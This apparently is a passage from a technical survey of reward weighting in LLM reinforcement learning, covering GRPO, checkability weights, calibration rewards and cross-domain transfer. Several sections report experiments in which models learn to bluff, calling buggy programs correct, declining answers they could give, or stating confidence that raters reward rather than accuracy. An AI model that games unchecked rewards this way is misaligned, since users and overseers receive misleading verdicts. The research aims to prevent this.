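Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A correct answer earns $s$ and a wrong one earns $-s$. The idea comes from human learning, where a hesitant correct answer may be a lucky guess and a confident wrong one suggests a serious misunderstanding. The checker is equally reliable in both cases because the tasks are mathematics problems with known answers.

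GRPO's standardisation causes a problem here too, because it can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, two with a confidence of 0.9 and two with 0.5. The rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −0.5 and −0.5, which standardisation turns into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then makes the less confident wrong answers more likely. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model without a safeguard, it soon produced only wrong answers, with confidence several orders of magnitude lower than normal.

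The safeguard limits the size of the reward to between 0.8 and 1. In the example, the rewards become −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.8, which still standardise to −1, −1, +1 and +1. The limit probably works because it removes the incentive to lower confidence further once every wrong answer has a confidence below 0.8. At that point, the wrong answers all earn −0.8 and the advantages are zero.

With the limit, Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.3% on MATH, compared with 63.1% for ordinary GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter version gained about 0.9 points. These modest gains don't show whether feedback on advice should count for less than feedback on programs, because the policy can assign high probability to an answer that nobody can check.

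### Which methods weight by checkability

The methods differ in what sets the size of the update:

| Method | What sets the weight |
|---|---|
| Training only on checked outputs | Checkability |
| Smaller share of prompts, or a fixed multiplier, for advice | Checkability, if the developer sorts tasks by kind |
| StepFun's separate rewards | Checkability selects the reward but sets no explicit weight |
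| HERO's ranking within groups | Checkability, since the checker outranks the reward model |
| HERO's weight on prompts | Spread of the reward model's scores |
| Inverse-variance average | Estimated error of each judge |
| Cai and colleagues' corrections | Estimated error rates of the checker |
| Ensemble penalty | Estimated error of each score, from disagreement |
| SignCert-PO | Estimated error of each advantage's sign |
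| ConfClip | The policy's confidence in its own answer |

A fixed multiplier of $w = 0.25$ follows checkability if a developer sets it because the output is advice, and estimated error if the developer sets it because audits found an index of 0.25. The two kinds of weight can diverge during training. Wen and colleagues' raters became less accurate while the tasks stayed the same, and a weight based on the task category would not have reflected that drop. Cai and colleagues recalculate their estimate at every step, combining 90% of the old value with 10% of the new one, but they can do so only because TinyV has an answer key.

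## When the weight changes which outputs a model produces

A weight on bakery advice can slow a policy's learning about bakeries if the weight differs between prompts. If it differs between answers to the same prompt, it can reward the policy for giving a different kind of advice.

### Between prompts and within a prompt

If a developer multiplies every update on bakery prompts by 0.25, as in the earlier examples, all the answers to one prompt get the same multiplier, so the weight doesn't favour one kind of bakery advice over another.

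Now suppose the developer weights each answer by how checkable it is. One answer to the bakery owner calculates the monthly loan repayment, which a program can verify. Another discusses whether customers would follow the shop to a new street, which only a rater can judge. If the developer multiplies the rater's score by 0.25, the discussion can receive a reward of at most 0.25, while the calculation can receive 1. Training then pushes the policy to write about repayments, even when the owner needs to hear about customers.

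Among answers to the same prompt, it matters a lot whether the weight multiplies the rewards or the advantages. Suppose half of the answers are checked and receive an average reward of 0.4, and the other half are rated and receive an average of 0.6.

| | Checked answers, average advantage | Rated answers, average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Ratings multiplied by 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
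| Advantages of rated answers multiplied by 0.25 | −0.10 | +0.025 |

Multiplying the ratings lowers their average to 0.15 and reverses the preference. Multiplying the advantages only weakens it. This holds generally if the policy first chooses a kind of answer and then writes it. Let $h$ be the probability of choosing a checked answer, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_u$ the average rewards of checked and unchecked answers, and $w_c$ and $w_u$ the weights on their advantages. The expected push towards checked answers is then proportional to

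$$h(1-h)\,(\mu_c-\mu_u)\,\big[w_c(1-h)+w_u h\big]$$

The term in square brackets is positive for any positive weights, so the sign depends only on which kind of answer earns more reward. A developer who distrusts ratings but doesn't want to reward checkability itself should therefore weight the advantages.

### The break-even point

Some training schemes reward checkability directly. For example, an unchecked answer might always receive a reward of 0.5, while a checked answer receives 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The expected reward for a checked answer is then its pass rate, so a model does better by attempting one only if it would pass more than half the time.

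At a pass rate of 0.4, a group of eight answers split evenly between the two kinds has an average reward of 0.45. Each unchecked answer has an advantage of +0.05, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A passing attempt gets +0.55 and a failing one −0.45, but failures are more common, so attempts average −0.05. Training therefore makes attempts rarer, even though it strongly reinforces each one that passes.

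More generally, if the unchecked answer pays $b$, an accepted answer pays $r$, and attempts pass at rate $p$, attempts pay better when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The pass rate depends on both the model and the task, so the same rewards can encourage checked answers from one model and discourage them from another.

### Three tasks with an unchecked way out

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether this comparison predicts where training ends. In each of their three settings, one answer earns a guaranteed reward and another earns a reward only if it gets past a checker.

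| Setting | Answer that pays $b$ | Answer that pays $r$ if accepted | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Underivable", with a list of everything that can be derived | A program that verifies the list |
| Python programs | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input on which the program fails | A comparison with a correct program on that input |
| School mathematics | "I don't know" | A number | The known answer |

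The puzzles are written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. If A and B are true, A and B imply C, and C implies D, then D is derivable. If the last rule is instead that E implies D, and nothing supports E, then D is underivable. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0.6 for a claim of "derivable" without one. Bottman and Oblomkov chose to reward unproved claims at all because they wanted to imitate programming, where tests can expose a fault but can't show that a program has none.

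For the programs, they took reference solutions to short exercises and changed each in one place, for example by replacing $n-1$ with $n-2$. Answering "correct" earned a reward of 0.3 on every program. Hidden tests would have exposed the altered programs, but the reward didn't use those tests, so each altered program represents a faulty program that the tests fail to catch. The paper uses "bluff" to mean answering "correct" for an altered program.

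The mathematics setting uses the same kind of reward as He and colleagues' abstention experiments: 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of $\lambda$, fixed for each run, for a wrong number. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards leaves every advantage unchanged and gives $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. The break-even penalty is then $p/(1-p)$. The starting model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so its break-even penalty was 2.34.

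Bottman and Oblomkov call a verdict honest if it is correct on an item where the unchecked answer would be wrong, such as "buggy" on a buggy program. In the mathematics setting, honesty means attempting the problem. A run survives if at least 60% of verdicts on such items are honest at the end, and collapses if at most 20% are. The table gives the pass rate before reinforcement learning and the nearest ratios at which every run with a working checker had the same outcome. "Sharpened" models had extra training in which only valid proofs and lists earned reward.

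| Starting model | Pass rate $p$ | Collapsed at $pr/b$ of | Survived at $pr/b$ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

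No run above 1 ended in collapse, so a measurement taken before training was a useful warning. The estimate is imprecise for programs, where runs at 1.25 were still changing when training stopped. Most entries are based on one or two runs.

In the mathematics setting, two models trained with a quarter of the break-even penalty declined to answer only 1% and 3% of new problems. With four times the break-even penalty, both models declined at least 99% of them, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

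These runs subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. For the two-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold ratio from about 1 to 0.77, where $r = b$, but they didn't train a model that way.

### Why honesty can fall first

The simple comparison leaves out correct programs. Training reinforces the verdict "correct" on those programs because it is right, and since the model uses the same parameters to judge buggy programs, it also becomes more likely to call them correct.

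Let $h_i$ be the probability that the policy calls program $i$ buggy. A program can affect this verdict only when its group contains both verdicts, so its influence is proportional to $h_i(1-h_i)$. Let $W_t$ be the sum of these terms over the buggy programs and $W_o$ the sum over the correct ones, and let $\tilde p$ be the pass rate averaged with the same weights. The buggy programs push towards "buggy" with strength $W_t(\tilde p r - b)$. The correct programs push towards "correct" with strength $W_o b$, and a share $s$ of that push carries over to the buggy ones. Honest verdicts therefore become more common only if

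$$W_t(\tilde p r - b) > s\,W_o b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\tilde p r}{b} > 1+\kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

For the puzzles, $\kappa$ has an extra factor of $c/b$. A derivable puzzle can also earn 1 for a proof, which makes the gap $c$ between the right and wrong verdicts larger than $b$. The derivation assumes small steps and replaces each item's influence on every other item with an average.

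For the Qwen coder, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 before training and $s$ was 0.89, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. This makes the requirement in the formula 1.92, or about 2.1 in terms of the plain pass rate, which is slightly higher than $\tilde p$. As training makes the verdicts on correct programs more consistent, fewer of those programs' groups contain both verdicts, so $W_o$ shrinks and the requirement falls towards 1.

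Runs between the two requirements should therefore get worse before they get better, and they did. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder went from recognising 66% of buggy programs to 26% at step 10 and 1% at step 20, then climbed back to 39% by step 100. A developer who looked only at step 20 would have concluded that the reward had failed. On the two-step puzzles, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then ended between 94% and 98%.

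Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip. In a single run at the same ratio of 1.25, the coder recognised 92% of buggy programs by step 10 and all of them by step 20, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

### Random pay and the race

Several puzzle runs recovered from below the threshold. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. When the model correctly answered "underivable", the lottery gave a reward of $r$ with probability equal to the starting model's pass rate, whether or not the accompanying list was valid. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the lists improved.

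At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, the share of honest verdicts fell steeply in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. The checker had raised the pass rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Attempting easier puzzles explains little of that rise. In the training samples, late attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about 1 of those points came from easier puzzles.

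The race in the paper's title is between two effects below the threshold. Unchecked answers crowd out attempts, but each remaining attempt gives the policy practice. Honest verdicts recover if the pass rate rises far enough while attempts are still common. At a ratio of 0.93, one run with the checker survived and the other didn't, although the two looked alike for the first 30 steps.

Before the runs on three-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov also used their model to make a recorded prediction that each of the three runs with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that all three lottery runs would collapse. None of the runs with the checker met the 60% standard, though they ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs. This prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, even with only six runs.

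The collapsed models kept the information needed to answer correctly, and the reward had mainly changed which verdict they gave. A simple classifier, fitted to the two-step model's activations before reinforcement learning, could still separate derivable from underivable puzzles after a collapse. It ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one between 92% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

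### Paying too much for checked answers

A developer who raises the reward for checked answers to prevent bluffing can raise it too far. Training on buggy programs affects how the policy judges correct ones, and vice versa, so when the reward for a counterexample is high enough, training on buggy programs pushes the policy to call correct programs buggy as well. From the starting models, Bottman and Oblomkov put this upper limit at a ratio of about 2.2.

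The table gives the verdicts on programs kept out of training. The last column for each model is the average of its other two.

| Ratio $pr/b$ | Qwen: buggy called buggy | Qwen: correct called correct | Qwen: average | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct | Phi: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% | 52% |
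| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% | 49% | 94% | 72% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% | 87% | 52% | 70% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though a counterexample to a correct program could never earn a reward. Someone who tracked only the buggy programs would have picked this ratio as the best setting. The reward also taught the models little about telling correct programs from buggy ones. The best settings raised the averages by only two to four points over the starting models, and each program run used a single random seed.

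Suppose a developer weights rewards by checkability, giving a reward of 1 for an accepted counterexample and, because nothing checks the verdict "correct", multiplying that verdict's reward by $w = 0.25$. The Qwen coder's ratio would be 0.735 / 0.25 ≈ 2.9, close to the setting at which it called more than half of the correct programs buggy. A weight of 0.37 would give a ratio of about 2, at which it did better. The right weight depends on how good the policy is at producing counterexamples, which changes during training and which the developer can't infer from how checkable the verdicts are.

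Similar side effects have appeared in less artificial settings. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which debugging models trained only on unit-test rewards learned to report bugs in correct code. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who tried to make a model less agreeable by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

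### Generous pay first, then less

A model that has practised can cope with lower pay, because its pass rate is higher and its verdicts on the other items have settled. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose a two-stage schedule:

1. Train with the checker at a ratio above 1, so that the pass rate rises.
2. Measure the new pass rate, and cut the payment to the intended level once the ratio at that level would also be above 1.

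On the two-step puzzles, the researchers trained a model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the reward to the level that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. Because the model's pass rate had improved, the same level now gave a ratio of 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. Unchecked claims reappeared, reaching about 8% of its answers to underivable puzzles, then became rare again.

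The effect was larger on the three-step puzzles, where sharpening served as the generous stage. At one reward level, the ratio was 0.92 for the starting model and 1.07 for the sharpened one. At that level, three runs from the sharpened model ended between 78% and 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for runs from the starting model.

The generous stage helps partly because the work is checked during it. When the lottery set the reward during that stage on the two-step puzzles, the pass rate didn't rise, and after the cut the share of honest verdicts fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The recovery suggests waiting for a ratio above 1 is more cautious than necessary.

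Bottman and Oblomkov tried the schedule only on puzzles, where large rewards did almost no harm to the other verdict. On programs, honesty rises from the start at a ratio of about 2.1 and the ceiling is about 2.2, so there is hardly any room for a stage with large rewards. The models were also small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and trained for at most 200 steps per run. Real advice has many more than two possible verdicts, and nobody can measure a pass rate for it in the same way. The direction of these effects probably carries over better than the thresholds do.

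### An agent with more than one task

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, open with the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication, which the tests don't measure.

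In their model, a worker divides effort between a measurable task and an unmeasurable one. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each, and let $C_{12}$ be how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of the unmeasurable task rises as the worker does more of it. If measurement of the first task is perfect, the best rate of pay for it is

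$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

If the tasks neither compete nor help each other, $C_{12}$ is zero and the employer should pay the full value $B_1$. If a little more effort on either task is worth 1 and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.6, the best rate drops to 0.4, because stronger pay would draw too much effort away from creative teaching. If the ratio is 1, the best rate is zero, even though the test has no measurement error. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay more than $B_1$. When the worker dislikes risk, measurement error moves the best rate closer to zero.

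A second result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will put in some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and detail, so an owner who pays a fixed wage can ask for both. Any bonus for finishing on time gives the builder a reason to put all the effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

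More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it. The simplest version of weighting lowers the reward only for what is hard to measure. By this reasoning, when the hard-to-measure and checkable parts of an answer compete, weighting should also lower the reward for the checkable part.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer with two workers give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. Training separate specialist models and distilling them into one follows a similar principle. But this can't separate the loan calculation from the discussion of customers when the owner needs both in one answer.

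### Which assumptions fit a trained policy

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this model to AI. They compare a reward function to a contract that can't cover every circumstance. A self-driving car may earn an accurate reward for arriving quickly and an unreliable one for letting other drivers merge. The designer may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the reward for cooperation has its full effect, and in some cases should leave out an easily measured reward altogether.

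The multitask model gives stronger reason for caution about weights within a prompt than about weights between prompts. A teacher has limited hours, but a policy that answers a programming prompt has just as much time for the next bakery prompt. Training on one can hurt or help the other through shared parameters, so the sign of $C_{12}$ between prompts has to be determined by experiment. Competition is much more certain within a prompt, because the answer has a maximum length and a policy that calls a program correct can't also call it buggy.

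A human worker also has personal goals and may dislike risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system has only the goals its designer sets. They argue that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then does well by its reward at their expense. This can happen even if the system doesn't dislike effort or risk. A version of the builder's problem arises if writing more about repayments leaves less room to discuss customers.

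Fixed wages have no close equivalent in model training. A worker on a fixed wage can still follow instructions, but a policy learns nothing from a prompt when every answer gets the same reward. The nearest equivalent is to skip reinforcement learning on that prompt and keep what the policy learned from good examples. Whether this preserves good advice depends on how much the policy learned from those examples and how its other training changes the same parameters.

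People also fill gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid only to move boxes across a room but still walks around a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but law, reputation and guilt give the worker reasons not to break one. A robot with the same reward would ignore the vase. A language model may do better because it has learned about such norms from text. But a reward for moving boxes does nothing to keep the model avoiding vases, and will make it avoid them less if knocking them over saves time.

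Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest basing the reward partly on broader results, much as an employer might sell a business to its manager. For example, an image-labelling system's reward could depend on whether users stay as well as on its labels. For the bakery, this would mean rewarding the eventual profit, which wouldn't be known in time for training.

### Learning to give answers that are easier to check

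Within-prompt rewards can also help, because the policy may learn to supply evidence it previously left out. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments at a ratio of 2, the share of valid counterexamples rose from 73% to 80% for the Qwen coder and from 71% to 77% for Phi. A valid counterexample is more useful than the bare verdict "buggy", because a programmer can run it and see the fault.

Prover-verifier games, in which a prover writes answers and a verifier learns to judge them, are an earlier form of this idea. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) described them, and *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) applied them to language models. Legibility here means how easily a reader can follow and check an answer. Bottman and Oblomkov note that these verifiers learn from problems with known solutions, which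 gives them some protection against rewarding answers that are merely easy to accept. Raters of strategic advice have no such solutions to learn from, and persuasive answers can mislead them.

In more recent work, models often have to give evidence that a program can test. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a code-judging system by Deng and colleagues in which a verdict receives little reward unless it comes with a counterexample that proves valid when run. When the reward depended on the verdict alone, the judge tended to give the more common verdict without testing the program. Li and colleagues train models to disprove mathematical statements with counterexamples that Lean verifies.

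Asking for evidence can reduce accuracy, because a right answer without acceptable evidence receives little or no reward. In about a quarter of its initial attempts on buggy programs, the Qwen coder gave the right verdict with an invalid counterexample. These attempts received no reward, while attempts that wrongly called the program correct received 0.3, even though the right verdict would have been enough for a user who needed only that. A policy can raise its reward by avoiding such answers and giving ones it can support.

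Whether a checkable form justifies some loss of accuracy depends on how many mistakes users catch and how much harm the uncaught ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy is right 80% of the time when it answers freely and 70% of the time when it must answer in a checkable form, and that users catch every mistake in the checkable form and none in the free one. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a caught mistake 0, and an uncaught mistake $-L$. Free answers are then worth $0.8 - 0.2L$ on average and checkable ones 0.7, so the checkable form is better if an uncaught mistake does more than half as much harm as a correct answer does good. A mistake about a bank loan or a prescription almost certainly does that much harm, but a mistake on a casual question may not. If users don't run the checks, the checkable form only lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

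### Paying for accurate confidence

Instead of avoiding answers that may be wrong, a model can say how likely they are to be right. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't encourage this, because it neither penalizes wrong guesses nor rewards the model for reporting doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

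The policy gives an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. Lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore reduces the reward by 0.24 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.56 if the answer is wrong.

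If the answer's true chance of being correct is $c$, the expected reward is

$$c - c(1-q)^2 - (1-c)q^2$$

The expected reward is largest when $q = c$. At $c = 0.7$, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating certainty gives 0.40. At $q = c$, the expected reward is $c^2$, which rises with $c$, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Some penalties for inaccurate confidence lack this property. The logarithmic score also makes an accurate confidence the best one to state, but its penalty has no upper limit. With a natural logarithm, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if the model stated 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so training would favour it. Damani and colleagues prove their result for penalties with an upper limit.

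They report much better calibration than with ordinary RLVR and no loss of accuracy, both on tasks like those in training and on others. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, trained Qwen3-8B with each reward and measured accuracy on three further tasks. RLCR scored 55% to RLVR's 50% on medical diagnosis, 17% to 19% on questions with missing information, and 27% to 29% on programming. These mixed and fairly small differences don't suggest that RLCR greatly reduces accuracy.

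Puri and colleagues then trained the model to list several answers, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. Here the choice of output did affect accuracy. On medical diagnosis, a list of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, up from 0.65 for three separate answers from the RLCR model. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, down from 55% for a single answer. On programming, the first answer improved from 27% to 48%, so the first answer doesn't get worse on every task.

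When a model states its confidence, each user can decide how much doubt to accept. A fixed penalty for wrong answers sets that level during training, and if the penalty is too high, the model can learn to decline nearly everything, as happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs.

A calibration reward still needs a checker that knows which answers are correct. If a rater's verdicts are used instead, the policy learns to predict what the rater will accept. In the earlier bakery example, the rater accepted all 25 pieces of confident advice, but only 5 were sound. A policy trained on those verdicts would get the most reward by stating 100% confidence in such advice, even though only 20% of it is sound.

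## What happens to the tasks that count for less

A low weight on bakery advice slows the policy's learning about it. This may do little harm if practice on mathematics and programs also makes the policy a better adviser. If it doesn't, the policy's advice improves little, and the people who ask for it get worse advice than they would have with a higher weight.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

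RLVR and RLHF usually differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, so a direct comparison of the two methods can't measure how much carries over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied prompts and rewards separately. They started every run from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without post-training, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings for each.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a checker that compared the final answer with an answer key, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without a key. Chat requests have no key, so only the reward model could score them.

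Two benchmarks measured conversational ability. On each, a judge model compares the policy's response with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons the policy wins. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for response length. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
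| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
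| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores hardly depended on the prompts or the reward. The run trained on mathematics with a checker scored 79.8%, and the run trained on chat with a reward model scored 79.2%, a difference of three problems out of 500. Repeating one of the mixed runs with a different random seed changed its score by ten problems. Only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics, so the chat run included about 220 of them. It fell behind mainly on AIME, a harder competition, where it scored 11.7% and the mathematics run scored 14.3%. The repeated run's AIME score changed by 1.5 points, so part of this gap may be chance too.

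The conversation scores depended on both the training data and the source of feedback. Training with a checker gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 29.9 and 35.1. With the reward model, the score was 34.3 after training on mathematics and 61.2 after training on chat. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same kind of checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3.

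In this experiment, training on chat did not interfere with mathematics, so there was no need to give chat a low weight to protect mathematics. The run that split its prompts between mathematics with a checker and chat with a reward model scored 81.0 on MATH-500, slightly higher than the run on mathematics alone. On AlpacaEval 2, its score was about halfway from the mathematics run's score to the chat run's, and on Arena-Hard it was about four-fifths of the way.

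Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in that run to bring them closer to the checker's scale. They report no other divisor, so the study shows the effect of a smaller share of chat prompts but not of a smaller weight. The closest substitute for a test of weight is a set of runs on fewer chat requests. With 1,000 requests and a quarter as many updates, AlpacaEval 2 reached 34.8, a little over half of the full gain, and MATH-500 reached 76.4, more than 60% of its gain. Conversation scores were still improving at 5,000 requests, while mathematics scores had nearly levelled off by 3,000.

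### One kind of feedback after the other

A developer can also train on the two kinds of feedback one after the other. Each stage in the next table used 5,000 prompts, so these policies had twice as much training as those above.

| First stage, then second stage | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a checker, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Many subjects with a checker, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
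| Chat, then mathematics with a checker | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then many subjects with a checker | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of training determines which gain lasts, but the evidence is mixed. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2, which looks like forgetting, but the Arena-Hard score rose slightly. The policy trained on mathematics last still scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained on chat last. It is clearer that no order seriously lowered scores on mathematics or Arena-Hard.

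### Learning to converse at all

The run on mathematics with a checker achieved 45% of the chat run's gain on AlpacaEval 2, without any chat requests. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the starting model could barely hold a conversation. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the starting model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after training on mathematics, so some of the gain must have come from learning to answer the question and stop.

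The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a larger Qwen model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the gain from mathematics with a checker as a share of the gain from chat with a reward model.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

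For the Llama model, almost nothing carried over from mathematics to conversation. Training with a checker on questions from many subjects even lowered its Arena-Hard score by a point. Developers normally teach a model to follow instructions before they start reinforcement learning, so the Llama row is probably the better guide to how much worse their models would be at conversation if it had a low weight, though the row covers only one small model.

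The transfer from chat to mathematics needs similar caution. Other Qwen models have improved at mathematics with random rewards, and the study has no random-reward run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward model's scores and how much almost any reward would have produced. An analysis of the wrong answers rules out the possibility that training only taught the model to present its answers properly. Faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted but correct answers never exceeded 2%. On Llama, training on chat and training on mathematics raised MATH-500 scores by similar amounts, but only three or four points.

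### Judges with the reward model's tastes

Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores the conversation responses by how good they look, as a reward model does. If both models give confident answers higher scores, a policy trained on the reward model's scores will win more comparisons whether or not its answers are better. A correct final answer is the only thing the judge looks for that the checker also rewarded, so the method of comparison partly explains the checker runs' low scores.

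Among the policies that Yin and colleagues trained with the reward model, those given more open-ended prompts wrote longer responses, with median lengths on AlpacaEval rising from 400 tokens for mathematics to 729 for chat. The researchers therefore recalculated the Arena-Hard scores with a correction for length and formatting. The chat run's lead over the mathematics run that used a checker shrank only from 15.2 points to 14.2. That rules out length and bullet points as the main cause, but the correction doesn't cover flattery, a confident tone or invented evidence. The change in Wen and colleagues' experiment would also have looked like progress if measured by win rate, although only the raters' approval had risen.

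A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the runs in the same order. The chat run's lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.0 points under this judge, down from 31.3, although all the scores were lower and the chat run still won more than twice as often. Policies trained with two smaller reward models also scored far above the checker runs, but those models had learned from the same preference data as the large one, so they would probably share its faults.

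The size of the lead also depends on when training stopped. After ten passes through the prompts, the chat run scored 45.1 on AlpacaEval 2, only about three points above the run that used a reward model on many subjects. Its score rose to 61.2 over the last five passes. The runs also lasted only 60 rounds of updates, whereas in Tao and colleagues' experiment, training on a reward model alone took until step 150 to ruin a policy's mathematics.

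The gain in conversation may still be real, since a policy that has never had feedback on travel questions is likely to answer them badly. But nobody counted the false claims in the responses before and after training, and a developer would need that count to know how much a low weight on chat gives up. It gives up a lot if the wins come from clearer and more relevant answers, but little if they come from persuasive mistakes.

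### Transfer between tasks that all have checkers

Experiments limited to checkable tasks avoid the problem of the judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five domains: mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, and agentic tool use. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then trained it using GRPO with verifiable rewards, either in one domain at a time or in all five together.

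Training on one kind of reasoning often helped with another. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 56.0% to 77.7%, but training on instruction following also raised it to 67.8%, science to 64.7%, and programming to 61.6%. Mixing all five domains raised it to 81.2%.

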